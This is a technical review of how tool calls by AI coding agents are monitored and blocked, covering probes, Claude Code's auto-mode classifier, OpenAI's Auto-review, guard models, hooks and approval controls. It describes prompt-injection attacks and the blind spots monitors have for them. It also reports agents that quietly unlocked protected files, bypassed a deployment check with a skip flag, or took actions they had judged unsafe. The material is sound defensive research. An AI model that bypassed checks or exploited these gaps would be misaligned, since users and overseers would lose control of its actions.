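Reading the arguments matters most when the agent calls the tool it needs but gives it the wrong input, because a forecast of tool choice can't detect this. Sinha did not score attacks that change an argument of a tool the user's task requires. This is a large gap for a coding agent, which may use the shell for nearly everything. The forecast would be "shell" both for listing branches and for deleting them.

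*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that a user has asked to split the cost of a team dinner by transferring half the total to a colleague. An attacker has planted a false "Correction" to the total in the data. The agent chooses the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount. The call looks normal, so a monitor would have to compare the amount with the original transaction and detect that the correction came from an untrusted source.

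Attacks that stay close to the user's task may also be more likely to succeed. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks whose goals resemble a legitimate answer or tool call but are wrong or harmful. These succeeded more often than attacks with fixed goals on all seven models, in both language and agent tasks. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the fixed-goal attacks succeeded in 3.2% of language tasks, while attacks aiming for a slightly wrong answer succeeded in 36.7%.

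A monitor that waits for errors would miss calls that are wrong but still valid for the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) corrupted 374 calls while keeping them valid. The corrupted calls ran normally, so a monitor of execution errors fired on only 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of uncorrupted runs of the same tasks.

Activation probes can detect some wrong arguments. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 750 tool-calling problems to each of 18 models. For 13 of the models, the most common error was a plausible but wrong value. Probes at the last token of the call had an AUROC above 0.80 for most of the models the team analysed. But to catch 90% of wrong calls of all kinds, the probes had to flag about 34% of correct calls on the largest models (70 billion parameters) and 50% to 60% on models with about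 8 billion. Healy and colleagues combined activations from the function name, the arguments and the closing delimiter. On gpt-oss-20b, their probe caught 53% of wrong calls, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Neither team tested its probes on half-written arguments.

There is some evidence that activations also carry information about hijacked arguments. In a test with six tools in *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), planted instructions got a malicious argument into 88.2% of calls. Weakening the component of the model's activations that distinguishes instructions from data reduced this to 12.4%, while accuracy on harmless arguments fell only from 92.5% to 91.2%. This was an intervention, not a monitor, but it suggests that a probe trained specifically on hijacked arguments might work.

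### Probes that read just before the call

Attackers who hijack tool arguments often target passwords and access keys, because an agent can leak one in a web address or an email. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tried to detect such leaks before the model writes anything. Their probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, rather than at the credential itself, and measures how far they are from those of ordinary prompts. A language model processes text from left to right, so those activations cannot reflect an attacker's request that comes later.

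On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated credential-seeking prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. The best text method scored 0.90, and a search for the credential in the output scored 0.73. The researchers also tested attacks, all kept out of the training data, that disguise the credential, such as by Base64-encoding, reversing or splitting it. Several disguises made the text detectors less accurate, but the probe stayed stable because it reads the activations before the model writes any output.

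The comparison is between attack and benign prompts, so the probe may detect the request for a credential rather than the agent's decision to reveal it. Sinha's experiment had the same exposure problem. On a mixture of public benchmarks, the probe caught 88% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

A second monitor looks for credentials that leak slowly. After each turn, it estimates how much the reply revealed about the secret, in bits, and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a limit. Chauhan and Revankar tested it on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. With a limit of 10 bits, it detected 90% of the attacks, at turn nine on average, and blocked no harmless conversations. A classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. The estimate can't exceed about 4.1 bits per turn, so the monitor needs at least three turns to reach its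 limit. The attacks it missed were mostly in conversations that ended early.

Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary. They built the small set of conversations themselves, and their probe relies on knowing where the credentials are. They did not test whether the probe transfers between models. The most serious limitation for agents is that neither monitor covers credentials in tool-call arguments, which they describe as a "severe structural blind spot". They recommend applying the same leakage count to the arguments before the harness sends the call.

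*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares probes at two points in simulated banking tasks: the "tool-input position" and the later point where the model commits to a call. The tool-input position is where a poisoned tool result enters the agent's context, not where the agent writes a call's arguments. With a false positive rate of 5%, probes on three models caught 97% to 100% of hijacked runs at the tool-input position and 53% to 87% at the later point.

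The probes were probably detecting exposure to the attack, which weakens the apparent case for an early alarm. One of the three models, Llama-3-8B, followed the attacker in every attacked run, so its harmless comparison runs can't have included any in which it read the attack and resisted. The lead time was also short. Across nine models, 89% to 100% of hijacked agents carried out the attacker's instruction in their next action.

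### When the model judges an action unsafe and still prefers it

A monitor could instead try to detect whether the model considers the action unsafe. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how closely this judgement matches the model's next action. They gave three open-weight models scenarios in which an action was possible but broke a stated policy. In one version, the model had to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it had to choose the next tool call, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the forbidden call and the alternatives.

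The models often correctly classified an action as one to block but still preferred to take it. This happened in 16 of 60 test scenarios for Qwen3-32B, 35 for Mistral-Small-24B and all 60 for Gemma3-27B. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in written reasoning. In about 6% of hijacked runs on Qwen2.5-14B, the agent used words such as "suspicious" but then obeyed the attacker.

A probe trained on activations from the ALLOW-or-BLOCK version could still distinguish forbidden from permitted actions when the model was choosing a call, with a best AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. But the information it detected had little influence on the choice. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards BLOCK, the preference for the forbidden call shifted only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as when they pushed in a direction derived from the choice of action. In another test, the model gave its judgement first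 and chose an action later in the same run. A push that strongly shifted the judgement affected the later choice no more than a random push did.

These rates measure preferences among prepared options, not calls that agents wrote and ran, so they may differ in deployment. They still matter for deciding when an alarm should fire. While the plan is forming, a probe that detects that an action would be unsafe does not reveal whether the agent will take that action. The same probe could help to decide whether to stop the agent once the tool arguments show what it is doing.

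The model's judgement also had more influence when it was written as text. When Chen and colleagues put an explicit BLOCK verdict in the prompt, all three models' preferences shifted strongly. After halting a call, a harness could therefore add the monitor's verdict to the agent's context before letting the agent try again.

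## Monitoring when the call is complete

Once the model has written the commit token, a monitor can compare the whole call with a written policy and the user's request before the harness runs anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The choice of role was the problem, since neither the request nor the general plan was dangerous. Claude Code's automatic check blocked the call because the role didn't match the request.

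### Which calls the classifier checks

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most commands and edits. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, hands most of these approvals to a classifier, a second language model that checks a proposed call before the harness runs it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode in recent versions.

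Many calls never reach the classifier. The harness allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. It ignores approvals broad enough to run any code, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier. The harness also allows edits to files inside the project folder because the developer can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the task). The branch deletion was a shell command, so the classifier would check it.

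The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the call, and its prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage reads the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's computation on the prompt.

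The prompt tells the classifier to judge a call by what it would do, not by how it looks. A chain of commands counts as one action, and if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier evaluates the script. It checks the action against more than 20 default blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion.

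### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. A separate probe scans those results and, if they look like an attack, adds a warning to the agent's context.

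When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

However, the classifier can't always determine where an argument came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123. The call is identical whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. The classifier also can't determine which folder `rm -rf "$VAR"` would delete if the variable's value came from the output of an earlier command. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code now blocks such deletions by default. The block clears if the user names the exact path or the agent reissues the command with the path written out. This rule effectively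 makes the agent put the path in the call, where a monitor can read it.

### How many dangerous calls get through

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary calls from its own employees' work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, and 1,000 synthetic data leaks.

| | False positives, ordinary calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
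|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the calls that the fast filter flagged, so it can remove blocks but never add them. On the 10,000 ordinary calls, it reduced the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to about 40. But it also let through some dangerous calls that the fast filter had caught, and these made up about three-fifths of the full pipeline's misses on overeager actions. The sample of overeager actions is small. The 17% miss rate is about nine cases out of 52, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

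In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something loosely related for the user's permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, overwriting history on the server, and the classifier accepts the request as consent even though the user never mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before, and the classifier treated that as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

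This error matters most when requests are vague, and an independent test suggests that the classifier handles such requests badly. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for infrastructure work with a clear goal but unclear scope or risk. The classifier judged 160 of the resulting actions that changed something. It missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so they don't regard these figures as contradicting Anthropic's. But the request "clean up old branches" is much closer to theirs than to an average call.

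### The August 2026 changes

Anthropic has since changed the classifier to partly address these problems. It now always blocks certain actions, such as sending secrets or code to an outside destination, whatever the user appears to have said, so its weakness at recognising consent no longer matters for these actions. A user who wants to take one must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

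Two other changes give the classifier facts that a call's text doesn't contain. Before a push or a pull request, it checks whether the destination repository is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, it receives the repository's current status, which shows what the command would destroy. A similar lookup could check whether a remote branch has another copy, though Anthropic doesn't describe such a lookup.

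Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and held back another. On the second set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

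Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. For the same reason, the retest is weak evidence of whether the 17% miss rate on overeager actions has improved. The best recent evidence may be a study of human testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the researchers showed the testers.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

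OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands, but it can't use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Codex agent that replaces the user in reviewing requests to go beyond these limits. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven.

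Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught |
| Synthetic prompt injections: remote code execution, theft of secrets, uploads to outsiders | 99.3% caught |
| The same test with destructive deletions and data tampering added | 90.2% caught |

The last figure appears only in a footnote, but it is the most relevant one for irreversible actions. OpenAI explains that the reviewer mostly let these cases through because it judged the damage not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. The 99.1% figure measures agreement with users, who may have approved some requests without reading them closely, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%.

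OpenAI's 90.3% catch rate is not directly comparable with the 83% implied by Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because OpenAI tested on synthetic overeager cases and Anthropic on real ones. Anthropic's classifier caught 94.3% of synthetic leaks.

The two companies also give the second model different material to read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where job abc123 came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't. But it also reads text that an attacker or a persuasive agent may have written, and OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands.

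Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results reflect the models more than the monitors, because even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with neither sandbox nor review, so the sandbox and review together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

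### A guard model trained on individual calls

Anthropic and OpenAI use general-purpose models for these checks. A guard model is a smaller model trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Developers built most guard models to moderate chat, and they transfer poorly to tool calls. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, a guard model with about 7 billion parameters, for tool calls. Before each call runs, TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history, the available tools and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The training reward was one point for three correct judgments, with a third of a point deducted for each wrong one.

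The table covers 1,220 AgentDojo calls, 352 of them unsafe. The final column is calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, a guard for agents | 97% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3, a chat guard | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, a chat guard | 2% | 1% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |

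The chat guards missed most of the unsafe calls, probably because a request to send an email or make a payment contains nothing offensive. GPT-4o and ShieldAgent-THU instead flagged harmless calls, and Mou and colleagues found that an attacker's instruction in the history was often enough to make such monitors do so. Sinha's early probes similarly confused exposure with behavioural commitment. A monitor that gives too much weight to the context can therefore make this mistake even when the call is complete.

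TS-Guard's separate question about the attack appears to help, since training on all three questions produced fewer false positives than training on the safety rating alone. Its result also compares well with Sinha's best early probe, which had a false positive rate of 34% at similar recall. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and mixtures of cases, but it is consistent with judging a finished call being easier than forecasting one.

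TS-Guard's 89% recall on the AgentDojo calls depends on treating its "controversial" verdicts as alarms. A developer who blocked only the calls it labeled "unsafe" would catch 53% of the unsafe calls.

Mou and colleagues also connected TS-Guard to a GPT-4o agent. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time whether the system ended the task after an alarm or returned the guard's analysis to the agent. But the agent completed 43% of its legitimate tasks with the system that returned the analysis, compared with 21% with the one that ended tasks after an alarm.

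### Risk that guard models register but don't report

A guard model's verdict may also leave out information that the model has computed. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested this with 180 pairs of trajectories. The two trajectories in each pair had identical messages and the same final tool call, and differed only in the description of the called tool. In one pair, the agent passes a user's login details to a tool. In the safe version, the tool's inputs are named "username" and "password", and each is explained. In the unsafe version, they are named "u" and "p" with no explanation, so the agent isn't told which one takes the password.

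Three guard models did no better than chance at rating the unsafe version in each pair as more dangerous. Jiao and Anderson then measured how far the activations at the last token pointed in the direction that separated unsafe from safe versions in other pairs. This measure ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. The activations therefore reflected a problem with the call itself, not just a badly described tool being present.

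These pairs are a narrow test of danger. A badly described tool makes a mistake more likely, but the researchers did not run the calls to see whether anything went wrong. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the last one, which a guard model uses to produce its verdict. This may explain why the verdict does not reflect the signal.

Jiao and Anderson used the finding to build TACIT, a set of probes that read the activations of an ordinary open-weight model while it processes an agent's trajectory. They scored it on six benchmarks with macro-F1, which averages F1 over the safe and unsafe classes. The strongest guard model scored 62.3 out of 100, a simple linear probe scored 80.7, and the best version of TACIT scored 86.2. Much of this advantage came from training on the same benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of training and tested on it, the best version of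 TACIT scored 65.7 and the strongest guard 61.1. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the linear probe scored 58.3, below the guard.

TACIT passes the agent's transcript through a second model, so it doesn't need the agent's own activations. A customer who can reach an agent's model only through an API could therefore still use this kind of probe. On one benchmark, the transcripts came from five other agents, including some running on GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the linear probe beat the best guard by 24 points.

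But TACIT scores complete trajectories. To use it on single calls, a developer would have to run it on the transcript up to each commit token, and Jiao and Anderson did not measure how well that works.

### Harm that a single call doesn't reveal

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Better classifiers would reduce the errors described so far, but a check on one call cannot detect some kinds of harm.

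Several harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user forbade. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that was reorganising a large codebase, where the project's instructions included a policy on protected files. When one of its edits failed, the agent noted that the file was read-only and searched for other protected files. It then ran `chmod +w`, which makes a file writable, and completed the edit without telling the user that it had unlocked anything. Developers run `chmod` all the time, and the edit itself was ordinary. Under the rules Anthropic published in March, the classifier would check the `chmod` command but would not receive the error message that explained it, and it would not check the edit at all.

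Auto mode and Auto-review both pass earlier calls to the second model, so they can in principle notice such a sequence. OpenAI reports that its reviewer caught 96.1% of the runs in a difficult monitoring benchmark. But a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions, so the figure doesn't show whether the rejection would have come before the damage.

The history can also be incomplete. A user may tell Claude not to push until they have reviewed the work. The classifier looks for this instruction in the transcript at every check, but the instruction may be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for any restriction that must hold. Subagents create a related problem, because the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message and makes every task look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when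 the main agent delegates a task and again when the subagent returns its results.

A command's effect may depend on files that the command doesn't show. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the classifier can read it in the previous tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier may have only its name. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) demonstrates a version of this problem with a deployment file that runs a script, which reads a list of permissions from a third file. After the deployment file was approved, only the list was changed. A gate that compared only the deployment file with its approved copy found no difference and ran the command, which now reported administrator rights among the permissions it deployed. A gate that compared all three files blocked the command.

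Finally, a monitor can't catch an action that never reaches it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Including these edits raised the overall miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%. The rate was highest, at 92.9%, for tasks that involved cleaning up old artefacts. The command-line tool the agents expected was sometimes unavailable, so they edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, with much the same effect.

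Codex has a different gap, because its reviewer doesn't check local commands that the sandbox permits. An agent could delete a folder of unsaved work inside the project without review. Version control might not help in either product, since it can restore only what the developer has committed.

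## How the harness stops, holds or reverses an action

A monitor's alarm doesn't prevent an action by itself. Other software has to refuse the call, hold it until somebody decides, or undo it afterwards.

### The hook before a tool runs

Many harnesses let developers attach their own programs, known as hooks, at fixed points in the agent's loop. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code describes one that fires after the model writes a tool's arguments and before the harness runs the call. The hook can be a shell script, a web service or a second model, and it receives the tool's name and complete input. In one example, a script checks shell commands for `rm -rf`. When the agent tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the script returns a denial, and Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason.

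A hook can return four answers:

- **Allow** normally lets the call run without a permission prompt.
- **Deny** blocks the call.
- **Ask** shows the user a permission prompt.
- **Defer** ends the turn with the call still pending, so that another program can collect a decision and resume the session later.

If the hook returns nothing, the ordinary permission rules apply. When several hooks check the same call, deny overrides defer, defer overrides ask, and ask overrides allow. A hook can also rewrite the input, for example by adding `--dry-run` to a deletion command. In auto mode, Claude Code may refuse the rewritten call because the classifier reviewed only the model's original input.

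Hooks fire only for the tools they name. A hook that names only Bash doesn't fire for PowerShell, which Claude treats as its main shell on Windows when that tool is enabled. A hook on the file-editing tools doesn't fire when a shell command rewrites a file. Another type of hook, which fires after a tool finishes, can change the output the model receives, but the command has already taken effect.

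### Pausing a run and resuming it

A person may take hours to answer a request for approval, so the harness needs a way to save the run and continue it later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, gives the example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the toolkit records an interruption instead of running it, and returns the pending call and the state of the run. The application can store that state, collect a decision and resume the same run.

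Frameworks handle pauses differently. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces in which a pause ends the run and the client starts a new one with the person's responses. In Claude Code, a deferred call stays in the session's transcript. When the calling program resumes the session, the hook fires again on the same call and can allow it, deny it or defer it again. A deferred call has no time limit, but Claude Code deletes saved sessions after 30 days by default.

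Claude Code's `defer` answer was designed for collecting input and is unreliable as a safety hold. It works only in non-interactive sessions, and only when the model makes a single tool call in the turn. If the model requests a branch deletion and a harmless listing in the same turn, Claude Code ignores the deferral and sends the deletion through the normal permission rules. A developer who needs a firm stop should use `deny`.

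### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check must finish before the action may run, while a parallel check runs as the agent continues. OpenAI's toolkit offers both for its input guardrails, which check a user's request. In its example, a small agent checks whether a customer-support request is really maths homework. If the check is blocking, the main agent doesn't start until it finishes. Running them in parallel saves time, but the main agent may already have called a tool by the time the check flags the request. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky.

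In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the first agent hands the work to a second one that deletes files, neither kind of guardrail checks the deletion. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out the conditions under which a monitor can guarantee that no unsafe action completes:

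- Every action passes through a checkpoint that can hold it.
- The monitor checks each action against an up-to-date record of what has already happened, and nothing else happens between the check and the action.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, always stops the action.

A parallel check doesn't meet the first condition, because it doesn't hold the action. The second condition is easy to overlook when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose an agent may spend $5,000 a day and requests two payments of $3,000 together. If the monitor checks both before the harness records either, both pass, and the agent spends $6,000.

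### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash, lose its network connection or take too long to respond. A harness that fails open lets the call continue in these cases, and one that fails closed blocks it.

Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open by default. A script blocks a call if it ends with exit code 2, but exit code 1, the usual Unix code for an error, doesn't block anything unless the script also printed a valid denial. The call continues if a safety script crashes with code 1, never starts because somebody mistyped its path, or reaches its time limit, which is ten minutes by default for most events. The call still goes through the normal permission rules, so the user or auto mode's classifier may still stop it.

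Developers can change this behaviour for scripts and web services with the `onFailure` setting. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls` while the script is missing. Claude Code should then block the command. If a hook written as a function in Anthropic's software development kit runs out of time, Claude Code blocks the call without any extra setting.

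*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) argues for failing closed everywhere. In Fokou's open-source agent system, any error in a check blocks the action, and a request for human approval is denied if nobody answers within 300 seconds. Fokou accepts that this will sometimes block legitimate work. OpenAI similarly advises developers of cybersecurity agents to block an action if its review times out or becomes unavailable. This seems clearly right for irreversible actions, since a blocked payment can go out later. For a file read, though, failing closed could halt a long task to prevent very little harm.

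### What happens after a denial

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent usually keeps working. Claude Code returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The instruction is needed because agents have worked around checks before. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check.

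After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the model and asks a person to step in. If the session has no user interface, Claude Code ends the process instead. After a mistaken denial, therefore, the agent normally has to retry only once. At Anthropic's measured false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it reached 20 mistaken denials. It could reach three in a row much sooner, because an agent that rewords a blocked call will probably be denied again.

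OpenAI's Auto-review also gives the agent a reason for each denial. Trębacz and colleagues found that, in internal use, Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. After the seven denials in their illustration, Codex found a safer path four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The overall figure doesn't separate cases where the agent changed what it was doing from cases where it just made a more persuasive request. Trębacz and colleagues monitor separately for attempts to game the reviewer, and the system stops a run after repeated denials.

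The monitor's memory can cause trouble after a denial too. If a monitor enforces the rule that the agent must never request an unapproved action, a single blocked attempt breaks that rule permanently, and the monitor will reject every later request, including properly approved ones. Ferrando recommends judging each request against the actions that actually took effect and keeping the failed attempt in a separate audit record. In Ferrando's tests, a gate built this way blocked a report that contained a secret and then allowed a clean one. Clearing the monitor's memory after each denial would be worse, because it could erase an approval or the record of its withdrawal.

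It isn't clear how long a denial continues to influence an agent. The closest evidence comes from *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents written corrections listing tools to avoid and steps to include before they repeated tasks they had failed. Immediately afterwards, 99% of the 173 reruns complied with the corrections. By the fifth tool call, 71% had still not broken any of them, and by the 13th, about half had not. On banking tasks, which were long and had many rules, the share fell below half by the eighth call.

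These corrections concerned ordinary mistakes and came at the start of a run, so a refusal in the middle of a task may have a stronger or weaker effect. Even so, a harness shouldn't rely on one denial, and it needs to check a similar call 15 steps later as strictly as the first.

### When an approval goes stale

An approval is based on the facts at one moment, and those facts can change before the action runs. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles insurance claims and may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer, so the original approval, though valid when given, no longer justifies the payment.

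Bhadane and colleagues separate the approval from the permission to act on it, which they call an allowance. When their controller grants an allowance, it records every fact behind the decision, such as the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the version of the rules. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses permanently, even if the old value returns. Immediately before the payment, the software that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance is still current. No new information may enter the record between this check and the payment, because the revised estimate could then arrive too late to stop the payment.

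For this claim, the harness could also use a simpler check, comparing the latest amount with the $5,000 limit just before paying, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. The recorded facts matter more when the rule only requires approval from the right person. In a second example, a senior underwriter approves a property insurance policy after reviewing three exceptions to the guidelines. An inspector then reports a fourth exception. The approval still comes from someone with enough authority, so a check that only looked for senior approval would let the policy through.

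The researchers tested the controller on 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after being granted. It detected all 15 and held 14 of the actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had left the system, so the controller had to compensate for its effect. People had to review 14 of the 43 proposed actions, compared with five under a system that never rechecked approvals. Because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison system that could not detect stale approvals, the test shows only that the controller follows its own rules.

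The hardest part in practice may be deciding which facts to record. In a separate test of five cases with many irrelevant events, tying each approval to every fact triggered 74 unnecessary rechecks, while tying it only to the relevant facts triggered none. But if the designer leaves out a relevant fact, the controller will treat a stale approval as current.

An approval also has to apply to the right action. Ferrando tested a monitor that required approval before an agent sent a report about a technical incident. The monitor blocked the agent when it had approval for one incident and tried to report on another, but let the same report through when the incident identifiers were removed. OpenAI's toolkit lets an application approve a tool for the rest of a run, which avoids repeated prompts but also approves later calls whose arguments the approver has never seen.

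Approval for the branch deletion could go stale in the same way. A user might approve deleting 14 branches, and a colleague might push new work to one of them before the command runs. Git's `--force-with-lease` option lets the command specify which commit each branch should point to, and git rejects the deletion of any branch that has moved. In Claude Code, the hook for a deferred call fires again when the session resumes, so it can also check the branches' current state then.

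### KAIROS: deferring the decision while the agent works

A pre-tool hook must either judge a call on what is known when it arrives or pause the whole run. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a system that postpones the decision while the agent keeps working. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and the system controls the machine's access to the project's files and the network. Scripts that the agent writes and runs therefore go through the same check as ordinary tool calls, which hooks on individual tools do not guarantee.

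In the paper's main example, an agent is setting up a code repository and finds an online guide that tells it to install a pre-commit hook. This is a script that git runs before every commit, and is unrelated to the hooks in Claude Code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. But an attacker may have written this one. KAIROS handles it as follows:

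1. **It checks the written policy.** The policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. KAIROS refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source and its destination may receive any sensitive data it carries. It defers everything else, including this script, which came from an untrusted guide.
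2. **It stages the change.** KAIROS writes the script to a copy of the project folder that only the agent can see.
3. **The agent continues.** It makes a commit, which runs the script. The script tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and KAIROS refuses the request.
4. **A reviewer decides.** The reviewer can be a person or, as in the experiments, a second language model. It receives the user's task, the history of the run and the origin of each value. Given the attempted theft, it rejects the script, and KAIROS discards the staged copy.

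The method of holding an action depends on what the agent needs next.

| Action | What KAIROS does after deferring it | What the agent receives meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Applies the change to a copy | The changed file |
| A network request that changes something, such as submitting a form | Holds the request and sends it only after approval | A stand-in result |
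| A network request that fetches something, such as a web page | Gets a decision before sending it | Nothing until the reviewer decides |

When KAIROS defers an action, it also holds the effects of the agent's later actions, since these may depend on a change that is never made. It then accepts or rejects the whole group together. KAIROS can discard files and requests, but it can't remove anything from the agent's context, so after a rejection it tells the agent which actions did not take effect and that the rest of the task still stands. The prototype can hold only one group at a time. If a second action needs to be deferred, KAIROS must decide on the first immediately, possibly before the evidence needed to judge it appears. If the reviewing model fails or returns an unreadable answer, KAIROS treats this as a rejection.

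On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defence and 2.7% with KAIROS. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it, a difference of only two or three tasks out of 97. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused everything KAIROS would normally defer. It stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The written policy therefore provides most of the security, while deferral and review allow legitimate work that the policy would otherwise block.

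It is less clear how much of this recovery comes from waiting, because the strict version removed both the delay and the reviewer. A reviewer that decided immediately, without seeing what the agent did next, might have recovered much of the same work. AgentDojo also simulates its tools in memory, so the researchers had to replace the virtual machine's file and network controls with an adapter for this test.

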